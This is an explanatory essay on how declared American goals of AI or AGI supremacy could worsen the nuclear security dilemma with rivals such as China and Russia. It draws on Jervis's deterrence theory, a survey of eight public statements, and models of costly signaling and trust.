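# Declared Goals of AGI Supremacy and the Nuclear Security Dilemma

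## What is the security dilemma, and how could a stated aim set one off?

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state responds, and both may end up worse off. The term dates from the early Cold War. Scholars use it to explain how states that want only to keep what they have can still drift into arms races and wars.

The same problem now comes up in debates over artificial intelligence. Some American officials, company heads and essayists say openly that advanced AI should give the United States, or a coalition it leads, a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A declared aim is a public statement, by a state or by people thought to speak for it, that the state seeks such a lead. The technology is usually artificial general intelligence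 (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the mere possibility of one country taking over the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense security dilemma. Nuclear weapons are central because they now keep the strongest states from imposing their will on one another.

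### How nuclear weapons deter an attack

No state can count on stopping a large nuclear attack before it reaches its cities, so safety depends on the threat of retaliation. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that attacking makes no sense because the attacker will be destroyed in turn. This holds only if the victim has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force will outlast a first strike to retaliate.

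Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities, threaten the survivability of its arsenal. Suppose a state owns 100 warheads and an attacker expects to destroy 90 of them. Ten would remain, each able to ruin a city, so a prudent attacker would hold back. If better sensors and more accurate missiles meant the attacker could expect to destroy 99, only one would remain, and missile defences might stop it. States guard against this by building more weapons, burying them in hardened silos, and hiding or moving them. The United States splits its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the submarines can stay hidden indefinitely, hundreds of feet down in a very large ocean. A state that doubts its weapons would survive can also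 adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before enemy warheads land, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

When both sides have a secure second strike, each is vulnerable to the other and neither gains by shooting first. Jervis thought this arrangement unusually stable. Both sides can benefit from it at once. It was also cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. If a rival spends heavily on the means of a disarming strike, a state can cancel the effort by spending much less on protecting its own missiles.

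A missile shield over a state's cities can threaten its rivals even though it looks harmless, because it would let the state attack without fearing retaliation. Some arms controllers of the period therefore opposed anti-missile systems around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they protected only the ability to retaliate.

Nuclear deterrence is limited because a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are extreme. Goldstein and Salib note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. An AI lead might therefore help a country win conventional and proxy wars even if every nuclear arsenal remained intact. A lead that could disable those arsenals would be far more dangerous.

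### Herz, Jervis and the two variables

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, John Herz (1950) traced the dilemma to the absence of any authority above competing groups. Each group fears attack or domination by the others and gathers power to escape it. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no one can ever feel entirely safe, this begins what Herz called "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation." He saw the atomic standoff of his day as an extreme case of a very old pattern.

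Jervis gave the security dilemma its usual modern form. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts, cut their trade and isolate their colonies, whatever Britain intended. Even good intentions could not have settled the matter, because a government cannot bind its successors and its neighbours have to plan for later leaders. In Jervis's account, the main driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it trusted wrongly. A state that could survive a surprise can wait and see, while one that could not will react to the first ambiguous sign.

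The severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. If a dollar spent on offence overcomes a dollar spent on defence, arms races follow. If striking first is also better than absorbing the first blow, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that offence had it, and they armed and mobilised accordingly, but the war showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

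The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Where they can, a state can arm for protection without alarming others, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor's purchases give warning of an attack. Fortresses, for example, are clearly defensive. Jervis also cited Russia's railway gauge, which was broader than its neighbours' and so made it harder to supply an invading army, whether Russia was attacking or being attacked. Combining the two variables produces four possible worlds, and Jervis gave a nuclear example of each.

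| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | The dilemma exists, but both can be fairly secure. Both sides rely on well-protected land-based missiles and think limited nuclear war impossible. |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on submarines, and both can hunt submarines very well. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on submarines that the other cannot find, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

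Submarines fall in the safest category for a reason that bears on AI. In 1978 their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines. Hunting submarines required anti-submarine forces, so a state content with the status quo could show it by not building them. But Jervis noted that anti-submarine work also has defensive uses. A navy has to study submarine hunting to learn whether its own boats are safe, and it wants the same equipment to protect merchant ships in a conventional war.

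### Why AI is hard to sort

General-purpose AI poses an acute form of the anti-submarine problem. Jervis's article predates it by decades, so what follows extends his reasoning. A model that schedules spare parts for an air force can also summarise intercepted messages and, given satellite images, help to find mobile missile launchers and rank them as targets. A foreign observer can learn little from the chips and data centres about which of these jobs the model does. Observers also get less warning than they would if a state were building new weapons, because moving a model from logistics to targeting may require little construction that a satellite could photograph. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that present measures of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

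The difficulty of telling offensive from defensive capabilities can be overstated. When delegates at the disarmament talks between the world wars despaired of separating offensive from defensive arms, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged to one category or the other, even without an exact line between them. An AI model cannot sink a submarine or shoot down a warhead by itself. It needs sensors, drones or interceptors, and other states can watch for those. The hardware that would carry out an attack is therefore less ambiguous than the general model.

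Analysts disagree about whether AI would favour attackers. Some fear that it could locate submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, as reported by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. The experience of 1914 suggests that even a mistaken belief that attackers have the advantage would be enough to do damage.

Because equipment reveals so little about intentions, observers look for evidence elsewhere. A French foreign minister argued at the interwar talks that any weapon can serve attack or defence, so one can only inquire into the purposes of the country that holds it. Public statements are one obvious source of evidence, however much a rival trusts them. Jervis thought that they could also shape beliefs about nuclear weapons. He wrote that other countries' ideas about whether nuclear superiority brings political gains came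 largely from the American strategic debate, as did Soviet ideas to a lesser extent. He concluded that American spokesmen could make superiority less useful by consistently calling it meaningless. By his reasoning, Americans who announce that AI supremacy will be decisive are making it more useful.

### Spirals and deterrence

People who accept all of this can still disagree completely about what to do. Their disagreement usually follows a contrast Jervis drew between two models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe the models as similar in kind and opposite in substance. In both, a government adopts a policy expecting the other side to comply, but instead helps cause a war.

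In the spiral model, the mistake is to threaten, because two states that seek only security take each other's precautions for hostility, and each new precaution confirms the other's fear. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera calls any conflict that feeds itself in this way a spiral, and counts the security dilemma as one of three sources. As an example of the thinking involved, Jervis's 1978 article cites Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who assured a Senate committee in 1949 that only a would-be aggressor had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson quoted the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. Anyone who reasons like this will treat a rival's alarm as proof of the rival's bad intentions.

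In the deterrence model, the mistake is to look weak, because the other side really is an aggressor and takes concessions as permission. Britain in the 1930s is the standard case. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances that a fair settlement would satisfy. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place, but that it "helped destroy Europe". Reassurance, which means words or actions intended to convince a rival that one does not plan to attack or coerce it, can therefore ease a spiral but encourages an aggressor.

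Jervis (2001) argued in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a state's conduct rarely shows which model applies, since hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile act. He used the Cuban missile crisis to show how much the answer depends on how far one traces the motives. The Soviet missiles looked like protection for Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research suggested that Nikita Khrushchev wanted them partly to press the Americans over West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But he cared about Berlin largely because he feared for East Germany and did not want a nuclear-armed West Germany, which sounds defensive.

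A declared aim of decisive advantage does not fit neatly into the security dilemma. In a pure security dilemma, both sides would accept the status quo if they could trust each other, and they fear each other because of a misunderstanding. But a rival that hears Americans call for the power to impose terms on it may understand them correctly, even if they want that power for defensive reasons, such as fear of what an authoritarian state would do with it. Jervis allowed for such cases in 1978: when leaders believe their own security requires others to be insecure, the problem becomes almost insoluble, and better communication does little to help.

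### Five links from a statement to a response

The argument that declared aims push nuclear-armed rivals towards dangerous responses can be laid out as a chain:

1. A state, or people thought to speak for it, declares that it seeks decisive advantage through AI.
2. Rival governments hear the declaration and attribute it to the government.
3. They think the aim feasible, or cannot rule it out.
4. They see their own nuclear deterrent at risk.
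5. They respond with more weapons, with faster launch postures such as launch on warning, or with faster AI work.

Each link can fail separately. Foreign officials may discount the speech as promotion if the speaker is a company head with shares to sell. They may take it as policy but doubt that the goal is achievable; Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. Or they may expect AI to become very powerful but still trust their nuclear-armed submarines as a deterrent. Goldstein and Salib give three reasons for such confidence: nuclear weapons run on old, simple technology, they are not connected to a network that a hacker could exploit, and seawater limits the distance at which engine noise can reveal a submarine. They leave open the possibility that AI might compromise the systems that transmit launch orders.

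How a frightened state would respond is also uncertain. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it, and they warn that such steps would raise the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. These are forecasts, and the state might equally seek an agreement or consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to forestall an imminent strike.

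The whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in six. The 70 percent figure is only illustrative, and the third link requires very little, because a government that cannot rule out losing its deterrent may act as though it expects to lose it. A rival can also reach the fourth link without the first three. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons might frighten it even if nobody in Washington had ever mentioned AI, as might its own planners' habit of assuming the worst. More missiles in a rival's silos are therefore weak evidence for the chain unless other evidence connects them to what Americans have said.

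## Who has said that AI should bring decisive military advantage?

Americans who want their country to lead in AI make three different claims, often together. The leadership claim is that the United States should have the best AI and the strongest economy built on it. The conventional claim is that AI should make American forces superior in non-nuclear war. The nuclear claim is that AI could let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival, or coerce it despite its weapons. Only the nuclear claim describes a direct threat to a rival's second-strike capability. Of eight prominent American statements made between June 2024 and September 2026, only one makes the nuclear claim outright, and it came from someone who held no public office.

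### An essayist and a company head

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series Situational Awareness in June 2024. He wrote it partly for the AI industry in San Francisco, which he accused of ignoring national security, and argued that "the United States must win." He expected superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, which could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He compared the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough.

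Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not apply to Russia or China. But Aschenbrenner also thought it likely that the leader in superintelligence could "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent" by finding its submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging its forces and shooting down whatever was left. He did not propose a first strike, though he wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. He dismissed hopes for a treaty as fanciful because either side could too easily break out of one.

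Aschenbrenner also admitted that he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party intended. He based his case on what the party could do with superintelligence and on its record of repression. This is the reasoning of the security dilemma, and a Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States if it followed Aschenbrenner's advice.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) for a general audience. It is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine and poor countries, but in a section on peace he proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he called the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits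 as the carrot. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would be isolated and better off giving up the contest than fighting "a superior foe". Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

Amodei did not mention nuclear weapons in that passage, but he wrote of a second Cold War with "a resurgent authoritarian bloc", whose obvious members have them. Telling a nuclear-armed state that it must stop competing or face a superior enemy is coercion, whatever weapons the enemy would use. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the strategy, reported in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He did not name them, so his report is weak evidence of what anyone in Washington intends.

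In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei asked whether a democracy could rely on its nuclear deterrent against an autocracy with powerful AI. He was not sure that it could, and he urged nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure. He also described how an attacker with an overwhelming drone swarm might bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war to stop drones. If the attacker were right, its conventional advantage would overcome nuclear deterrence without an attack on any missile or submarine.

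In the same essay, Amodei argued that democracies can answer autocratic threats only if they "match and outclass them militarily". He argued that a coalition that predominated in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, and he wanted democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Read together, these passages suggest that the large American lead he wants might undo China's deterrent, just as Chinese AI might undo the American one, but he did not draw that conclusion.

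Amodei made the conventional claim most vividly in a third essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), addressed above all to American policymakers. He predicted that AI would become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone production and weapons research. A nation three years behind, he suggested, might resemble medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. He proposed a milder political programme than in 2024, in which members of the coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs, countries less like the founding democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would belong. The coalition would still aim to "contain and outcompete" governments committed to repression. Anthropic itself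 has argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and that their firms have already built "the tools for AI dominance".

### What American officials have said

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made the best-known recommendation in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote it as calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission set a technological goal and did not mention disarming anyone, but its model was the programme that built the first atomic bombs.

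President Donald Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI, in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The White House followed in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, written for federal agencies, industry and the public. *Winning the Race* argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain both economic and military benefits. Most of the plan concerns innovation, data centres, exports and diplomacy, and it expects military strength to follow from leadership in AI.

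The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made the plainest official statement of the conventional claim. In the Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy, dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered senior leaders and military commanders to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". He wanted an "AI-first" force that kept its lead over adversaries and was more lethal and efficient. Of the seven projects chosen to lead this effort, one brings elite military units together with technology innovators to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and another will develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not do what its makers intend.

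In the public text, Hegseth named no rival country and mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor AGI. He did include a project on deterrence, "Project Grant", which is supposed to turn it from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could describe better ways to test how an adversary reacts to exercises and patrols, or something more threatening. Hegseth also referred to a classified annex, and foreign planners can only guess at its contents.

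The memo was an internal order, but the Department of War also publicized it. Its press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised to make the United States the "world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". *Pentagon Reveals New AI ‘Acceleration’ Strategy* (Machi, 2026) reported that Hegseth was at Starbase, SpaceX's Texas site, on 12 January, and described the strategy as part of an effort to stay ahead of "peer adversaries". Russian state media had reported the promise by the next day, and the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried their report in *Pentagon Announces Launch Of AI Development Strategy For Defence Sector* (2026).

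The armed services have adopted the same language. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink called the strategy essential to keeping American "air and space dominance". That phrase usually refers to conventional war, but the Air Force also operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and nuclear bombers, so foreign planners may find it hard to assume that its AI will serve only conventional forces.

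Trump returned to the theme in September 2026, without explaining what the winner of AI would gain. Rendall and colleagues quote his proclamation "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mint (2026), reprinting a *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted a post of 14 September: "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." In the same post he attacked what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, so he was addressing domestic opponents as well as Beijing.

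### One statement in eight

The table sets the eight statements against the three claims.

| Statement | Main audience | Leadership | Conventional superiority | Power to disarm or coerce a nuclear rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, June 2024 | AI industry, Washington | Yes | Yes | Yes, outright |
| Amodei, October 2024 | General readers | Yes | Yes | Coercion implied, nuclear weapons not mentioned |
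| US-China Commission, November 2024 | Congress | Yes | Not stated | No |
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Agencies, industry, public | Yes | Military benefits expected | No |
| Department of War, January 2026 | Military commanders | Yes | Yes | Not in the public text |
| Amodei, on the risks of AI, 2026 | General readers | Yes | Yes | Feared in an autocracy's hands |
| Amodei, on AI policy, 2026 | American policymakers | Yes | Yes | Containment, nuclear weapons not mentioned |
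| Trump, September 2026 | American public | Yes | Not stated | No |

Only Aschenbrenner says both that AI could destroy a nuclear deterrent and that the United States should have such AI first. On a broader reading of "coerce", Amodei's October 2024 essay would also count, because the bargain he described works only if nuclear-armed adversaries feel they have no choice. Both are private statements, and no official document among the eight comes close to making the nuclear claim.

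Official language makes these claims easy to confuse. Trump's order names economic and security purposes in one sentence, and Hegseth quotes that sentence before calling for lethality. In INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), analysts at the Pentagon's National Defense University judged that the department's strategy intentionally combines military, economic and geopolitical aims. Witnesses in Congress do much the same. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the science and manufacturing that AI could transform. It is hard to tell from the word "dominance" whether Americans seek better factories, better armies or immunity from retaliation.

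### Whose words are policy?

A foreign government can ask whether each speaker can commit the United States, and whether orders or money followed his words. The president most clearly has the power to commit the country. His executive order directs federal agencies until he or a successor revokes it, but his social media posts don't order anyone to do anything.

Hegseth's memo is also an instruction with deadlines. The seven projects had to give first demonstrations within six months, and AI suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. But The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon's budget did not follow the strategy, and that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. An observer would take the declaration less seriously after looking at the spending than after reading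 only the press release.

The commission can only make recommendations, but similar language has appeared in later policy. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research, in November 2025, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Hegseth then told the Pentagon to use the mission's computing platform to benefit troops and weapons developers. The mission is a research programme, not a race to AGI. Still, an analyst in Beijing who had ignored the commission because it was only advisory would have had reason to reconsider.

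Company heads' statements are the hardest to relate to government policy, as Anthropic's recent history shows. The firm won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was the first to put frontier AI models on classified government networks. According to The Cipher Brief, talks then collapsed because Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Amodei complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals for chip controls and regulation. A government that read his essays as a statement of Trump's plans would therefore be badly misled.

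Another reason to be cautious about AI companies' predictions is that they may serve the companies' commercial interests. The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition.

But the quarrel with the Pentagon was about limits on the use of AI. Both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Hegseth's memo told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which leaves little room for a company's own restrictions. A rival has more reason to discount the restraint in Amodei's essays than the ambition, because the government shares the ambition and has tried to remove the restraint.

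Aschenbrenner is an essayist, and his views do not commit any government. If he matters abroad, it is because he explains at length what winning AI would mean, including for submarines, while officials such as Trump leave this out. A foreign analyst looking for the reasoning behind an official slogan might use Aschenbrenner's, and would then attribute to the government a claim it has not made.

### How the race story spread

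Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, titled his 2026 chapter on the race narrative *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, find that the belief in a race has taken hold in the United States although China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The dates of the American statements suggest that the idea moved towards the centre of government. A private essayist made the full argument in June 2024, a company head published his version in October, an advisory commission endorsed a race to AGI in November, and the White House put the word "race" in the title of its plan in July 2025. This sequence does not prove that officials got the idea from essayists, since governments had been talking about leadership in AI for years and officials could want to stay ahead of China without any theory of superintelligence.

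*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with three co-authors, describes technology firms as power brokers in the American-Chinese contest. Recent events give this label some support, but the brokers do not all want the same policy. Amodei calls it senseless to sell chips to China and compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, flew to Beijing with Trump in May 2026 for a summit at which semiconductors were a central subject. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, in an essay of August 2026 quoted by Rendall and colleagues, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Each can influence what the government does, but a foreign ministry could not rely on any one of them as the government's spokesman, because another would soon contradict him.

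### What Chinese and Russian leaders have declared

China stated its aim before most of these Americans did. In July 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to reach a world-leading level in AI and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan was mainly about leadership in AI, but it also called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research and envisaged conventional military uses.

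American intelligence agencies describe this ambition in sharper terms. In their March 2026 threat assessment, they judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief. That is a fair inference, since China cannot become the leader while the United States remains in first place. But the word "displace" makes a goal China set for itself sound like a plan against the United States. Chinese readers may similarly interpret "dominance" as a plan to disarm them.

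Mint reported that Xi Jinping has said AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and that he has pushed for an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. In September 2026 a top Chinese official described AI as the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of rivalry with the United States. Z.AI and other Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the firm would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. None of these statements describes AI as a way to disarm a nuclear power.

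Vladimir Putin made the most sweeping declaration by any head of state. On 1 September 2017, the first day of the school year, he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly on the technology, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. In that remark he did not explain how an AI leader would come to rule the world, or mention nuclear weapons. Western writers have quoted the line about ruling the world ever since as though he had been announcing a strategy rather than speaking to pupils.

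## Why would a rival give weight to words as well as weapons?

A foreign government that hears Americans call for AI supremacy has to decide how much the words reveal about what the United States will do. Some scholars of international politics think it should ignore the words and watch the weapons. Others think that beliefs about intentions drive arms races and wars, and that even an enemy's words can change those beliefs.

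### The case for counting only weapons

The political scientist John Mearsheimer holds, in his theory of offensive realism, that great powers can never be confident about one another's intentions and that prudent states therefore prepare for the worst. Sebastian Rosato set out the reasoning in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security. Even in a democracy, he wrote, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie if pressed. Outsiders who try to infer the plans from a state's goals do little better. Historians with access to the archives still argue about whether imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even a correct reading would not last, because leaders, alliances and technologies change.

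If this is right, talk of AI supremacy does little harm, because China and Russia would prepare for the worst whatever Americans said. As Rosato noted, a state that seeks only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals, so even proof that Americans wanted AI dominance only out of fear might not reassure Chinese leaders.

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered a longer article by Rosato. The general objection to his position is that a rational state cannot ignore information. If peaceful states take some action more often than aggressive ones do, an observer who sees it should become less afraid. For this reason, Yoder and Haynes (2020) call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational behaviour in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, though they allow that it may describe how frightened people behave.

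In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Jervis asked which information deserves belief. He distinguished signals, which a state can send whether or not they are true, from indices, which a state cannot fake because faking them would take too many resources or because they are too much a part of the state. A presidential post about winning AI is a signal, while the number of missiles in a country's silos is closer to an index.

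### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and leaves everyone's options unchanged. A costly signal is an action that a state with hostile intentions would be unwilling to take, so observers can learn something about the intentions of a state that takes it. Likewise, a costly signal of resolve is an action that a state unwilling to fight would avoid. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can send costly signals. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning.

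Building data centres is expensive, but it is a poor signal of military intentions because a company selling chatbots would build the same ones. A boast made to win votes may be more binding than it looks, because a president who has promised supremacy at every rally would lose political support by signing a treaty that gave it up.

Many scholars have concluded that adversaries learn nothing from each other's words alone. Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear bargaining during the Cold War, wrote that words are "not inherently credible when they emanate from an adversary." Trager (2010) disagreed in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, citing a case from 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany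 moved no troops and made no public commitment, yet from then on Russia expected it to support Austria.

Trager's explanation is that the reply was dangerous to give. It might have driven Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's worst enemy, and a German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. The reply itself did Germany no harm, but both sides knew that Russia's reaction could do a great deal. Trager compares this to a job applicant who claims to be an experienced pilot. The employer can believe the claim, at least partly, because an applicant who lied would be in danger when flying the plane.

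Cheap talk can inform a rival only when the two sides share some interest. Economists have shown that it conveys nothing in a pure contest, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Nuclear rivals do share an interest, since both want to avoid mutual destruction.

It also works only if the speaker has thought about the foreign reaction, as Bismarck, the German chancellor, had. An American politician attacking domestic opponents of data centres may not have considered it, nor may a company head trying to impress investors or an official defending a budget. Such speakers benefit from boasting at home and seldom suffer from the alarm it causes abroad, so a rival has good reason to discount what they say.

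### How much should a declaration change a rival's mind?

A rival can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how much to discount a declared wish for supremacy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States is aggressive, meaning it wants to coerce or disarm others, and an 80 percent chance that it is merely fearful. Suppose also that aggressive states declare a wish for supremacy 90 percent of the time and fearful ones 60 percent of the time.

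Out of 100 states like this, 20 would be aggressive, and 18 of those would make the declaration. Of the 80 fearful states, 48 would make it too. A rival that hears the declaration is therefore dealing with one of 66 states, 18 of which are aggressive. Its estimate of the chance that the state is aggressive rises only from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

Now suppose that fearful states make such declarations only 30 percent of the time, perhaps because they worry about frightening others. Then 24 of them would speak, along with the same 18 aggressive ones, and the estimate would rise to 18 out of 42, or about 43 percent. The aggressive states have not changed their behaviour at all. In general:

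odds of aggression after the statement = odds before × (how often aggressive states say it ÷ how often fearful states say it)

A rival therefore learns from a statement only to the extent that harmless states would avoid making it. If both kinds of state declared a goal of supremacy 90 percent of the time, the rival's estimate would stay at 20 percent, however menacing the statement sounded.

By this standard, American talk of "dominance" in AI should carry little weight, because it is politically useful at home and many American politicians would use it whatever their intentions. But Aschenbrenner claims that the leader in superintelligence could destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Few harmless governments would declare that as an aim, so a rival should become much more worried if an American official ever did.

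Repetition can mislead a rival who forgets where the statements come from. If the analyst in this example treated eight declarations as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by one and a half, the estimate would rise from 20 percent to about 86 percent. But Americans who talk about AI supremacy read and quote one another and respond to the same rewards, so eight declarations may provide little more evidence than one.

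### Kydd's account of trust

Whether a rise from 20 to 27 percent matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. Andrew Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is benign, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Yoder and Haynes present a version of his model in which a benign state gets 2 points if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation and 0 if both compete. It loses 1 point if it cooperates and the other side exploits this.

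If benign partners cooperate and hostile ones do not, then at a trust level of *t*, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) points on average and competing is worth *t*. Cooperating is therefore better when *t* is above one half. The rival in the earlier example began with 80 percent trust, and the declaration lowered this to 73 or 57 percent. Both are above one half, so a rational rival would keep cooperating.

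But if the state would lose 3 points by being exploited, it needs more than 75 percent trust to cooperate, so it would cooperate at 80 percent but not at 73. For a loss of *L* points the threshold is *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), so a loss of 99 points would require 99 percent trust. A state facing a loss that large would behave much as Mearsheimer expects, and would have been competing before anyone made a speech. Words matter most to a state whose trust is barely above its threshold. Losing a nuclear deterrent would be among the worst losses a state could suffer, which suggests that American words already make no difference to some nuclear states.

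Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that states can also build trust through reassurance if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. The states start with an issue important enough that a hostile state would want to cheat, but not so important that a benign state would be afraid to cooperate. Cooperating on that issue shows good intentions, and the states can then move on to more important ones. In Kydd's later work, this is possible no matter how little they trust each other at the start.

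Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, at Purdue University. They randomly made each player benign or hostile and told both players that the other had a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of being benign. The players first chose whether to cooperate at stakes that varied, then guessed each other's type and chose again for up to a dollar. As Kydd predicted, benign players cooperated with each other most often when the first-round stakes were moderate, but they did so much less often than in his model. When trust began low, two benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes.

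The experiment suggests that low trust is harder to repair than Kydd's theory implies. If so, a statement that lowers trust a little could do damage that would be hard to undo with later gestures. But the players were students playing for a dollar, not governments, and they could not talk to each other, so the experiment did not test the effect of declarations.

### Why people believe hostile words more readily than friendly ones

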